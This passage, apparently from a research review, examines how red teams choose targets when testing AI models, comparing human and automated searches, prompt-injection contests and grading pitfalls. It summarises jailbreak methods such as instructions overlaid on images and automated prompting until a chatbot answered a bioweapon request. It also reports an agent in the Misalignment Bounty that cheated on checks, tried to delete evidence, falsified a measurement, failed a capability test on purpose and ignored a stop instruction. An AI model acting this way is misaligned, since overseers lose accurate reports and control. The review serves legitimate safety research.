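If people's untrained intuition is poor, teaching them where a model tends to fail might help. Mozannar and colleagues had earlier tried this with GPT-3.5, but people who had been taught its weaknesses did not answer questions more accurately with the model's help. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) examined each step of the process to find out why.

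They began by checking whether there was anything to teach. For each group of similar questions, such as one school subject, they calculated two numbers:

coverage = errors in the group / all the model's errors

error ratio = errors in the group / correct answers in the group

Coverage is recall applied to a whole group. An error ratio of 0.5 means the model gets one question in three wrong, and Stringham and colleagues treated any group at or above that level as worth teaching. On a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, sorted by the skill each required, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which contained 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which contained 11.2% of its errors. Failure patterns do exist, but a better model may have fewer obvious ones.

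The next experiment tested whether automatic methods could find the patterns. A language model scored how well each method's descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 to 5. The method from the earlier study, which groups questions by their embeddings and asks a language model to describe each group, never averaged more than 3.25. Descriptions that scored about 3 often left out something important. Giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common worked better in most cases, with averages between 2.86 and 4.47. So part of the problem may have been that people were learning inaccurate descriptions.

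Finally, Stringham and colleagues changed the measure of success to whether people could tell when to use the model, because a person may correctly avoid it on a question and still be unable to answer. Twenty participants, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, went through 20 questions before and after learning descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses. Eighteen improved. The effect was large (a standardized difference of 0.88), and one of that size would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0009).

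The results varied widely by subject. Accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% on global facts and from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, but fell from 50% to 8% on machine learning and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. The average across subjects, weighted equally, rose from about 42% to 55%. Where accuracy fell, people seem to have applied descriptions to questions that didn't really fit them. Predicting from a table of past failure rates by subject avoids this mistake, provided that someone has labelled the questions correctly.

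The study had no group that repeated the questions without teaching, so some of the gain could come from seeing them twice. It also used the automatic descriptions from the earlier study, and better ones might have helped more. The result is promising for red teams because about an hour with a summary of known failures improved people's guesses, especially among participants without graduate training in computer science. New testers could probably benefit from reading such a summary before they choose targets.

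### The comparison nobody has made

No published study appears to have compared red teamers, or any other specialists in AI failures, with a simple predictor on the same questions. Carlini's players were compared with a rule on the same questions, but the rule predicted 50% for every question, so it couldn't identify which ones the model was more likely to get wrong.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is an experiment by Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) in *ALMANACS*, a benchmark for testing whether explanations of a model's behaviour help anyone predict it. Its yes-or-no questions cover subjects a red team would care about, such as harmful requests, power seeking and misinformation. The questions have no agreed right answer, so the task is to predict the probability that the model will answer yes.

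Ten hired labellers each spent 40 hours predicting the behaviour of a small open model, making 1,848 predictions in total. Before each prediction they saw the model's answers to ten similar questions, sometimes with an explanation of those answers. Given the same examples, GPT-4 predicted the model's behaviour better than the labellers did on almost every topic, with or without explanations.

GPT-4 is a kind of mechanical predictor, but not a simple one. Mills and colleagues also scored several simple rules on the full benchmark by the distance between predicted and actual probabilities (lower is better). The figures here are averages over 12 topics for the same small model.

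| Predictor | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.21 |
| Average of three nearest neighbours | 0.16 |
| Always the average answer | 0.15 |
| Logistic regression | 0.11 |
| GPT-4 with ten examples | 0.10 |

Logistic regression came very close to GPT-4, even though Mills and colleagues had chosen questions to be hard for the regression. It might well have beaten the labellers too, but the comparison would have been unfair because it learned from 500 answers for each type of question, while they saw ten at a time. The nearest-neighbour rules did worse than always predicting the average, which suggests that similarity can mislead a formula as easily as a person. The labellers were not red teamers, so we can infer little from their loss to GPT-4 about people who attack models professionally.

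Much larger studies have tested "assessors", programs that predict whether a model will answer a given question correctly. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports an AUROC of about 0.84 for one assessor across 15 models, but includes no human predictions of the same results. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for assessors, provides models' results on individual questions from popular datasets.

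Because results like those are already available, the missing study would take fairly little work. Researchers could give 20 experienced testers a few hundred of the questions, ask each to rank them by how likely the model is to get them wrong before seeing any answers, and compare the testers' lift with that of an assessor and a table of failure rates by category. This would settle the matter only for wrong answers. To study harmful behaviour, researchers would first need a large random sample of prompts with graded responses, which takes more work to collect.

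## Human and automated searches for failures compared

Several studies have had people and programs search for a system's failures and counted what each found. These counts reflect both skill at choosing where to look and skill at making the system fail there. In most of the studies on language models, the organisers chose where to look, so the results mainly reflect skill at eliciting failures and depend heavily on persistence. An older experiment with web pages tests the choice of where to look more directly, because people chose the pages themselves.

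### Paying people to beat a classifier

Advertisers don't want their adverts to appear beside hate speech or pornography, so advertising companies use classifiers to detect pages that contain them. The hateful pages that a classifier misses are hard to find by random sampling because less than 0.1% of pages contain hate speech. Suppose a classifier is right about 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones. Someone checking random pages would go through about 20,000 to find one hateful page that it had missed, and would also find about 1,000 harmless pages that it had wrongly flagged.

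In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small jobs, to submit pages that a classifier would get wrong. Workers earned 1 cent for every five submissions, plus up to 50 cents for each mistake they found.

The researchers needed several tries to get the incentives right. At first, workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded. When the researchers showed them the classifier's decision immediately, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that it had flagged, which were easy to find but much less important. Some cheated by submitting random pages and claiming that the classifier was wrong. The final version had a separate task for each kind of mistake and paid more when the classifier was more confident in its wrong answer. The largest rewards were therefore for unknown unknowns, errors that a system makes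 with high confidence.

Attenberg and colleagues compared the workers with a common quality check, which divides the classifier's confidence scores into equal bands and samples the same number of pages from each. The check finds more mistakes than plain random sampling because it includes more pages the classifier is unsure about.

| Classifier | Errors in the sample from each band | Errors in workers' submissions |
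|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | over 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

A quarter of the errors the workers found were of the most serious kind, in which the classifier was 100% confident that an offensive page was harmless. Most errors in the sample had scores close to the boundary between the two labels.

The workers' hit rates probably somewhat overstate their ability to predict failures. Workers saw how the classifier labeled a page before they submitted it, so they could drop pages it labeled correctly without having them counted as misses. They could also search the whole web, which is closer to inventing candidates than to ranking a list.

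The two searches also found different kinds of errors. A new classifier trained on some of the errors that workers found did well on the rest, so those errors had patterns in common. But it did poorly on the errors from the sample, and a classifier trained on the sample did poorly on the errors that workers found. A team that used only one of these searches would have missed much of what the other found.

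### Why testing uncertain cases misses confident mistakes

Testing the cases a model is least sure about is a sensible way to find as many mistakes as possible. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier labels 1,000 pages with 55% confidence and 99,000 pages with 99% confidence. It gets 450 of the first group wrong and 990 of the second. A team that tests the 1,000 least certain pages finds 450 mistakes, while testing 1,000 random pages would find about 14, so the lift is about 31. But the team finds none of the 990 mistakes in the second group, which are more than two-thirds of the total.

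The problem is worse when the classifier is badly calibrated. If its builders never thought of a certain kind of hate speech, it may give every such page a high score for harmlessness. The gap in its training then causes both the mistake and the confidence, so the rule puts these pages at the bottom of the list.

Attenberg and colleagues acknowledge that sampling more of the pages the model was uncertain about would have found more errors per page checked. A company might still prefer the errors the workers found, because it already has a warning about the uncertain pages but none about the mistakes the model makes confidently.

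### An algorithm for finding confident mistakes

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) presents a way to search for confident mistakes without relying on people's hunches. An algorithm chooses the cases, and a person supplies the correct label for each.

The algorithm starts with all the cases that a classifier has put in one class with more than 65% confidence. It divides them into groups with similar features and similar confidence scores, and gives each group a short description. It then chooses which group to test next. This is a "bandit" problem, named after slot machines. A gambler must choose between a machine that has paid well and one they have hardly tried.

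The algorithm tests one case from each group and after that always picks the group with the highest score. Leaving out some adjustments, the score is:

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of tests so far and n is the number in that group. The reward is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, minus a small labelling cost. Suppose group A has had ten tests and four mistakes, and group B has had two tests and no mistakes. Ignoring labelling costs, A scores 0.40 + 0.70 = 1.10 and B scores 0 + 1.58 = 1.58, so the algorithm tests B. If B's next three tests also find no mistakes, its score falls below A's and the algorithm returns to A.

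Lakkaraju and colleagues' algorithm is close to the simplest predictor, the past failure rate by category, but it forms the categories itself, updates the rates after every test and gives a bonus to categories with few results. It also adjusts the calculation as a category runs out of untested cases.

One experiment used a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of cats that were not black, which confidently labelled white dogs as cats. With a budget of 20% of the cases, the search algorithm did better at finding errors than choosing cases at random or choosing those the classifier was least confident about. It also did better than two rules that picked the images least like the training data, although those rules needed access to that data and the algorithm did not. The algorithm often tested the groups containing white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and rarely tested the white cats.

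These results are encouraging, but the test suited the method, which relies on confident mistakes occurring in clusters. In three of the four data sets, the researchers had created clusters by leaving certain kinds of example out of the training data. In the fourth, they trained a classifier on reviews of electronics and tested it on reviews of books, and an existing bandit algorithm did slightly better than theirs when both searched the same groups. They also reported "regret", the gap between a method's total reward and that of the best possible policy. A difference in regret doesn't translate directly into a number of extra mistakes found.

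These experiments had no human searchers, so they don't show whether the algorithm would have beaten Attenberg's workers at finding mistakes. The algorithm needs a list of cases to search, whereas the workers could submit a page that nobody had collected.

### People and programs on the same challenges

Early programs for red teaming language models found a limited range of effective attacks. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, which announced the company's 2024 research on making automated attacks more varied, acknowledged that such programs often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work.

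*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on Crucible, a platform with 30 security challenges built around language models. It counted each user's work on each challenge as one case. Users solved the challenge in 69.5% of the cases in which they used any automation, compared with 47.6% of those in which they worked entirely by hand. Among the automated cases, they solved 63.1% of the 187 in which they also did manual work and 76.9% of the 160 in which they used automation alone.

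Much of this advantage may come from persistence. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0. The researchers classified sessions partly by volume, labelling those with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual before using other methods for the rest. Only 1.97% of all attempts succeeded. If every attempt had that chance independently of the others, a session of 8 attempts would succeed 15% of the time and one of 472 would almost always succeed. This is only a rough guide, because the success rate per attempt ranged from 28% on the easiest challenge to 0.03% on the hardest. But the difference in volume could easily explain the whole gap.

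Users also chose whether to automate. Those who could write a program to do it were probably more skilled to begin with, which would make automation look more effective than it is. But people are more likely to automate a challenge after their manual attempts have failed, which would make automation look less effective.

Successful manual attempts took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones. Mulla and colleagues suggest that people sometimes find a good approach quickly by intuition. They also point out that people don't write a program for a challenge they can solve by hand in five minutes, so the manual times include many easy challenges.

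*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result. In a contest with over 500 participants, people collectively succeeded on every one of a selected set of tests, compared with 69% for an automated search. Collective success on a test requires only one participant to succeed. If 500 people each had an independent 1% chance, at least one would succeed 99.3% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence for holding a large contest, but little evidence about the intuition of a typical tester.

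### Contests and trained attackers

A contest on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, produced a large set of results from human testers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The same contest gives very different impressions depending on what one counts:

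| Model | Share of attempts that succeeded | Share of 37 scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 35.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro looks 17 times as vulnerable as Claude Opus 4.5 by one measure and less than three times as vulnerable by the other.

Participants could switch freely between scenarios, so they had some choice about where to look, but they didn't rank the scenarios beforehand, and the organisers scored only their attacks. The results do provide past failure rates for three kinds of agent: 4.82% for agents that use software tools, 3.13% for those that operate a computer through its screen, and 2.51% for coding agents. A red team using these rates would start with tool use, but both models in the table failed more often when operating a computer than when using tools (1.1% against 0.6% for Claude, and 16.2% against 8.9%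 for Gemini). Failure rates averaged over many models can therefore mislead a team that is testing only one.

OpenAI later used scenarios from this contest to test GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios and human red teamers in 13%, but it isn't clear that the two figures measure the same thing. The technical paper, also titled *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), describes the measure as an average attack success rate, not a share of scenarios. In the original contest, no model failed in more than 8.5% of attempts, so the human figure is probably not a share of all attempts either.

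GPT-Red also had advantages unrelated to intuition. It could test attacks on the target before submitting one. Contestants could do this too, but none made as many tries. GPT-5.5, a model without GPT-Red's special training, did about as well as people without access to the target and much better with it. GPT-Red had probably also practised far more than almost any contestant. Its practice on OpenAI's earlier models took about as much computing power as the company uses for the reinforcement learning stage of training a recent GPT-5 model.

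Wallace and colleagues say in a footnote that the result does not make GPT-Red universally better than human red teamers, who may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it does not consider. In another of their experiments, the attacker could choose which of ten tasks to attack next. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding failures. This experiment had no human testers, and its results don't show how much of GPT-Red's advantage came from choosing tasks well and how much from better attacks.

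The results of an automated search can also go out of date once developers train a new model on the attacks it found. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red's success rate on the contest scenarios then fell below 4%. None of the contestants' original attacks worked on the new model. A low rate after such training is good news, but weaker evidence about failures outside GPT-Red's search.

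AI developers still pay people to search for failures. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), organisers reran the contest several times up to August 2026, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the partners.

Automated searches are probably much cheaper per failure than human ones. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports that its automated system for testing agents generated successful attacks for at most $0.10 each. The human contest's $40,000 prize pool works out at about $4.60 per success. The comparison is very rough because the targets and definitions of success were different and neither figure includes staff costs. AutoRedClaw's first 500 successes covered all nine of its risk categories, which is good coverage of a known list but no evidence that a program can identify a category the list leaves out.

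### How retries and graders change the score

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that red teaming has no standard definition of success. The most common measure, the attack success rate, can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of goals reached after any number of attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison that reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreaking method and 31% for another. The first method could submit the most promising of 392 responses to each prompt, while the second had only one response. The gap could therefore reflect the number of tries as much as the quality of the methods.

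An example shows how far retries can distort a comparison between a person and a program. Suppose a model has 100 possible failure locations, of which 50 are completely safe. At each of the other 50, the program's attacks succeed 1% of the time and the person's succeed 5% of the time. The share of all 100 locations where an attacker succeeds at least once in k independent attempts is:

success rate = 0.5 × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)

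| | 8 attempts per location | 472 attempts per location |
|---|---|---|
| Program (p = 1%) | 3.9% | 49.6% |
| Person (p = 5%) | 16.8% | 50.0% |

With equal numbers of attempts, the person does better. But if the person makes 8 attempts and the program makes 472, roughly the averages on Crucible, the program appears three times as good (49.6% against 16.8%). Each of its attempts is still only a fifth as likely to work. Neither has shown any skill at choosing locations, because both tried all 100 of them.

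A team may still be right to prefer the program. If 472 automated attempts cost less than 8 human ones, the program finds more failures for the money. But a lower cost per failure would not show that the program is better at predicting where the model is weak.

Randomness in the model's answers has a similar effect. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses to each prompt under many settings. About 20% of single responses counted as successes under all but the most random settings. But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 rose as the settings became more random, because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

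Graders' mistakes add to the problem. If a is the true success rate, the reported rate is on average:

reported rate = a × (share of real successes the grader catches) + (1 − a) × (share of failed attacks it wrongly counts)

Suppose 2% of attacks succeed, and an automated grader detects 90% of those but wrongly counts 5% of the failed attacks as successes. The reported success rate is then 1.8% + 4.9% = 6.7%, and nearly three-quarters of the reported successes are false alarms.

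Retries make grading errors much more serious, since every extra attempt is another chance for a false alarm. If a grader wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes, and its errors are independent, it would report at least one success in 98% of searches that make 392 attempts, even if the model never failed. Automated searches make far more attempts than people do, so a careless grader would inflate their results more. Someone should check a sample of the reported successes by hand before comparing the totals.

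Goals differ between studies too. In most of the prompt injection scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and conceal it in its final answer to the user. On Crucible, a user had to solve a puzzle with a definite answer. The success rates of 8.5% in the first and 47.6% in the second therefore don't show which group of people was better at finding failures.

### When the model is more capable than the tester

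Even good human testers may find it harder to make models fail as the models improve. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested this with language models as both attackers and targets. They ran four kinds of jailbreaking attack on more than 600 pairs of models, allowing up to 25 attempts at each forbidden request, and measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

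More capable attackers did better, and their average success rose almost in a straight line with their test scores. But success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues describe this with a curve:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(1.73d − 0.79))

Here d is the capability gap, ln(A / (1 − A)) − ln(T / (1 − T)), where A is the attacker's test score and T is the target's. The numbers 1.73 and −0.79 come from the median curve across the targets. To forecast how human testers would do, the researchers assumed that a person would score 89.8%. The formula then gives:

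| Target's score | Forecast success rate for a human tester |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% (equal to the tester) | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |

The forecast is much less certain than the curve. No human took part, the strongest attacker in the study scored only about 62%, and a test score is a crude measure of skill at red teaming. Attackers' success was more closely related to their scores on social science questions than to their scores on science and engineering questions, so a persuasive person might do better than their overall score suggests. People also reuse tricks that worked on earlier targets, which the four automated attacks could not do. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their test scores predicted, probably because of their safety training.

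The human contest offers only weak support for the forecast. Across its 13 models, more capable ones tended to fail slightly less often, but chance could easily explain the correlation (−0.31, p = 0.3). Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% on Kimi K2, although the two models had similar scores on a hard science test. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general capability. A red team deciding which models to worry about should probably look at each developer's past results before capability scores.

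If human attacks do become less effective, people may still be as good at guessing where a model is weak, and they could leave a program to attack the targets they pick. But testers learn where models fail by seeing them fail, and at the contest's rate for Claude Opus 4.5 they would see one success in about 200 attempts, which would give them much less to learn from. A human team finding nothing would also be weaker evidence that a model is safe, since the team may have looked in the right places without being able to make the model fail.

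## How red teams choose what to test

Ordinary red teams have to choose their own targets, mostly by judgment, whereas the organisers chose them in most of the contests and experiments just described. Team members decide whose behaviour to imitate, which harms count, which specialists to recruit and, once testing begins, which leads to follow. Published accounts describe these decisions fairly well but rarely include the results that would show whether they were good.

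### Working backwards from harm

Microsoft's AI Red Team, founded in 2018, had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* reports that 45% of the products were apps and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins and 15% were copilots (AI assistants for other software).

The testers described in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) choose what to attack by starting from a harm that could happen in the real world, then working backwards to the ways someone could cause it. In their experience, this is more likely to produce useful findings than starting from a favourite attack.

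Microsoft's testers anticipate harms by considering what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model may not understand instructions in base64, a way of encoding text, so attacking it with encoded messages would probably waste time. A given model can also be far more dangerous when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing. The testers describe using these considerations to guide their judgment, though a team could turn them into a simple score like the ones Dawes recommended.

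Red teams also need a threat model, a set of assumptions about who might cause harm and how. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* contrasts malicious attackers with users who mean no harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident, although most safety research assumes an attacker. A team that imagined only attackers would have little reason to test how a chatbot treats a grieving user, or whether an image generator draws bosses as men. Microsoft's team tested both, running each image prompt 50 times and labelling the results by hand.

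The team automates much of the repetitive work with PyRIT, a program that rewrites prompts, runs attacks and scores responses. It can also repeat a test many times to estimate how often a failure occurs. People still set the priorities, define new kinds of harm and design attacks that combine several weaknesses. Specialists judge answers in fields such as medicine, where AI graders are less reliable.

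Bullwinkel and colleagues base this case for human judgment on experience. They did not compare the team's priorities with those produced by a formula, and many of their examples are about inventing tests or judging answers, so a formula could still be better than people at ranking a list of targets.

The testers do report one case where they found fewer problems than they seem to have expected. Microsoft had given its Phi-3.5 models safety training only in English, but the models' refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over "surprisingly well" to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Results like this are valuable because nobody can judge how well testers predict where failures are by looking only at their successes.

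Choosing which products to test may matter as much as choosing targets within each one. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 100 red team operations in 2025, and nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026. The periods differ, and one operation can cover several products, but the team evidently cannot examine everything in depth. It has years of results from similar products, so past failure rates would be worth trying as a way to choose which products to test.

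### How a laboratory and a government institute assign effort

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 most intensively for severe harms. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company treated the models as having "High" capability in cybersecurity (the second-highest level in its framework for that area) and in biological and chemical risk. It planned its safeguards around threat models for cyberattacks and biology, then had its own experts and outside testers look for gaps.

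For more routine kinds of forbidden content, OpenAI built difficult tests around cases where its existing models had responded poorly. This resembles the past-failure predictor, except that people chose the cases. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests do not represent error rates in ordinary use, which it estimates from a uniform random sample of conversations. Its test of resistance to jailbreaks also reuses attacks from internal red teaming, so testers' past findings partly determine what OpenAI measures now.

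SecurityBrief reports that Microsoft has a system, RAMPART, that turns red team findings into repeatable tests. Reusing findings this way is sensible because the tests can show whether an old failure has come back, but they cover only places where somebody has already looked.

The UK's AI Security Institute sets research priorities partly by how severe and widespread a harm could be, whether it threatens national security, and whether the most advanced AI makes it worse. These criteria mostly concern the consequences of a failure rather than its likelihood, so a table of past failure rates couldn't replace them, though it could help the institute choose tests within each research area.

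People can also choose a target and use a program to test it repeatedly. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute's experts asking a chatbot for help with a biological weapon. When it refused, they used a program to send thousands of questions and prompts, and the chatbot eventually answered.

### Following a lead or dropping it

In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) studied how and why people attack language models. They describe red teaming as a manual, "limit-seeking" activity that depends on teamwork and an "alchemist mindset", and identify 12 strategies and 35 techniques. Testers now have much more automation, but they still must decide what to try next after a surprising answer or a refusal.

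One of Microsoft's operations shows why it can help to keep testing after a model refuses. The testers tried to get illegal content from a model that accepts both text and images. It usually refused typed requests, but often complied when they placed the same kind of instructions on top of a picture. Someone who had tried only typed requests might have concluded that the model was safe.

Testers can also give up too soon on the right method, since a model that refuses a few times may still have a real weakness. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute warned that low-budget tests may understate the cyber risks of new models. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's advice that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

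Evaluators testing agents also have to decide which parts of a long record of actions to read closely, because they can choose a good test and still miss the failure by reading the wrong part. The AI Security Institute has released Transect, an open-source tool to help with this.

### Vague goals and easy targets

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviews six real exercises and 104 research papers. The exercises more often had broad goals, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, than specific ones. Developers hoped broad goals would lead testers to try many different things, but some testers with little time kept returning to the same kind of risk because it easily produced harmful answers. Crowdsourced testers had roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task, so risks that take longer to expose may have gone untested. Two other exercises lasted six or seven months, and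 experts with more time chose different risks and explored them in more detail.

Testers who keep returning to a risk where failures are easy to find are informally using past failure rates. A formula that always picked the category with the highest failure rate would also neglect categories with few tests, so Lakkaraju and colleagues' search algorithm gave those categories a bonus.

The review describes a trade-off between vague instructions, which may produce findings with little relevance to real use, and specific ones, which may bias testers towards the organisers' concerns. It also reports that in all six exercises, testers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. This is good evidence that human testers add something to those methods, but it doesn't show that they looked in the best places.

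In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), Feffer, Qian and colleagues later measured how much instructions matter. They reviewed 228 exercises and methods, then rewrote the instructions from each of five real exercises to name different harms at three levels of detail. An AI attacker used the 45 versions to make 22,500 attacks on five open models.

On average, changing the broad kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, while changing the target model shifted them by about 1.31. Those shifts would raise a typical success rate of 17% to about 20% and 21%, respectively. The choice of harm mattered almost as much as the choice of model, but neither effect was very large, and three kinds of harm and five models are too few to compare the two effects precisely.

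More detailed instructions sometimes made the attacks less successful. Against GLM-5.2, the largest target, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general, but only about 5% of the time when they named a particular type. The more specific instructions apparently produced requests that the model was more likely to refuse. The researchers conclude that coverage is "largely a design decision, not a discovery". Human testers may respond to instructions differently from the AI attacker, but they are also unlikely to report harms that they never try to elicit.

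A tester's training and habits also narrow the search. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse sets of attack prompts. Twenty saw red teaming as a search through a vast space of possible prompts. The other two, who had a background in language processing, saw it more as detecting known kinds of bad content. Nineteen of the 22 worked only with single exchanges, so they would miss failures that develop over a long conversation. Most interviewees were PhD students and only three came from industry, so company red teams may have different habits.

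### An open call for misbehaviour

An organisation can ask the public to propose targets instead of choosing them itself. Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, did this for five weeks in August and September 2025. It received 295 submissions and gave prizes of $250 to $1,000 to nine of them, or 3% (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, *Misalignment Bounty*, 2025).

Each entrant supplied a task and a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where an AI agent could attempt the task. Palisade ran the submissions with an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model, used another model to look for misbehaviour in the logs, and had people make the final choice.

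In six of the nine winning scenarios, the agent broke rules or tampered with something to solve a puzzle or pass a check. One wrote a program to solve a puzzle it was supposed to solve by hand, then tried to delete the file recording its cheating. Another changed a measured running time from 0.7 to 5.21 seconds because the checker rewarded large differences. In the other three, an agent deliberately failed a test of dangerous abilities, released another agent it was supposed to shut down, or ignored an instruction to stop.

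Palisade selected these nine cases using eight criteria, so they do not show what people proposed in general. The organisers wanted scenarios that were new, easy to explain and likely to spread online, so they discouraged well-known cases such as cheating at chess. A simple predictor would instead rank places similar to known failures higher. The bounty was therefore a better test of people's ability to invent failures than of their ability to rank them.

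The 3% acceptance rate is also a poor measure of entrants' intuition. A rejected entry may have produced real misbehaviour that was too familiar or too contrived for a prize. Turtayev and colleagues note that entrants could refine their submissions until they met the criteria, so a winning entry may have gone through many failed drafts. Palisade published the submissions, but nobody has a complete record of the ideas entrants tried and dropped.

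### Why a list of successes is not enough

The AI Security Institute reports that one exercise on agents identified 62,000 vulnerabilities. That number is a good reason to worry about the agents, but it doesn't show what the testers left untried. Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* similarly warns that readers may misinterpret failure counts without information on methods and coverage.

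Even complete logs of successes and misses have this problem. Suppose two teams each run 200 tests on the same chatbot. They choose from four categories, each with 500 candidate prompts or conversations, and each candidate either always makes the chatbot fail or never does.

| Category | Share that would fail | Team A: failures / tests | Team B: failures / tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 10% | 5 / 50 | 5 / 50 |
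| Privacy | 20% | 10 / 50 | 20 / 100 |
| Images | 30% | 15 / 50 | 15 / 50 |
| Long conversations | 20% | 10 / 50 | no tests |
| All | 20% | 40 / 200 | 40 / 200 |

Both teams report 40 failures and a hit rate of 20%. But Team B missed a whole category, which contains 100 of the 400 failures on the list. Its log doesn't show this, because it records only where the team looked.

The table also shows that neither team did better than chance. The base rate is 20%, so both have a lift of 1. In a real exercise nobody would have the second column, so either team could easily mistake its 40 failures for evidence of good intuition.

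### Writing predictions down first

A simple remedy is to record predictions before testing and choose some of the tests at random. Each tester writes down how often they expect the system to fail in each category, including those they would rather skip. The team then draws some of its tests at random from the whole list and puts as much effort into these as into the rest. The right number of random tests depends on the budget and on how rare failures are.

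Recording predictions without also running random tests could make the problem worse. Suppose Team B's leader had predicted failure rates of 10% for medical advice, 20% for privacy, 30% for images and 2% for long conversations. The team's results would match the first three predictions exactly, making the leader look like an excellent forecaster.

If the team had instead chosen 40 of its 200 tests at random, about ten would have been long conversations, and on average two of those ten would have failed. If the true failure rate were 2%, two or more failures in ten would happen less than 2% of the time. Two failures would therefore give the team good reason to doubt the prediction and test more long conversations.

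Random tests without predictions would reveal the neglected category, but not which testers had anticipated it. After a striking failure, people can easily believe they expected it. If testers record dated predictions, the team can score each of them, and a formula can make predictions for the same list. Graders should not know which tests were random, since knowing could affect how carefully they check the responses.

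When testers give up on a target, they can note how many attempts they made and how likely they think it is that more would succeed. Someone else can later retest a few of these targets, chosen at random. If new attempts succeed on many of them, the testers are giving up too early.

Testers whose views change as they explore can revise their predictions as often as they like, even hourly, provided they write down each new version before seeing the results it covers. Red teams could also take very little time to explain why they prioritized one vulnerability over others and to report significant risks they knowingly left untested, as Feffer and colleagues suggest in their 2024 review.

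A random sample cannot reveal kinds of failure that nobody has put on the list. But a team can record who proposed each new category and whether testing it later revealed failures, which would help the team learn which testers are good at proposing new categories worth testing.

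## Statistical predictors of where language models fail

Red teams mostly choose their targets by judgment, but a team that has kept its results can also use them to choose targets by rule. In the most direct test of such rules on language models, Broadwater and Broadwater asked which prompts that had passed five runs would fail if run many more times.

A prompt counts as a hidden failure in this test if it passes the first five runs and then fails at least one of 150 others. If it fails in a share p of its responses, the formula given earlier makes the chance of that (1 − p)^5 × (1 − (1 − p)^150):

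| Share of the prompt's responses that fail | Chance that it counts as a hidden failure |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 14% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 10% | 59% |
| 50% | 3% |

This design is therefore good at detecting prompts that fail roughly 1% to 10% of the time. The first five runs usually expose the prompts that fail more often, and even 150 runs miss most of those that fail less often.

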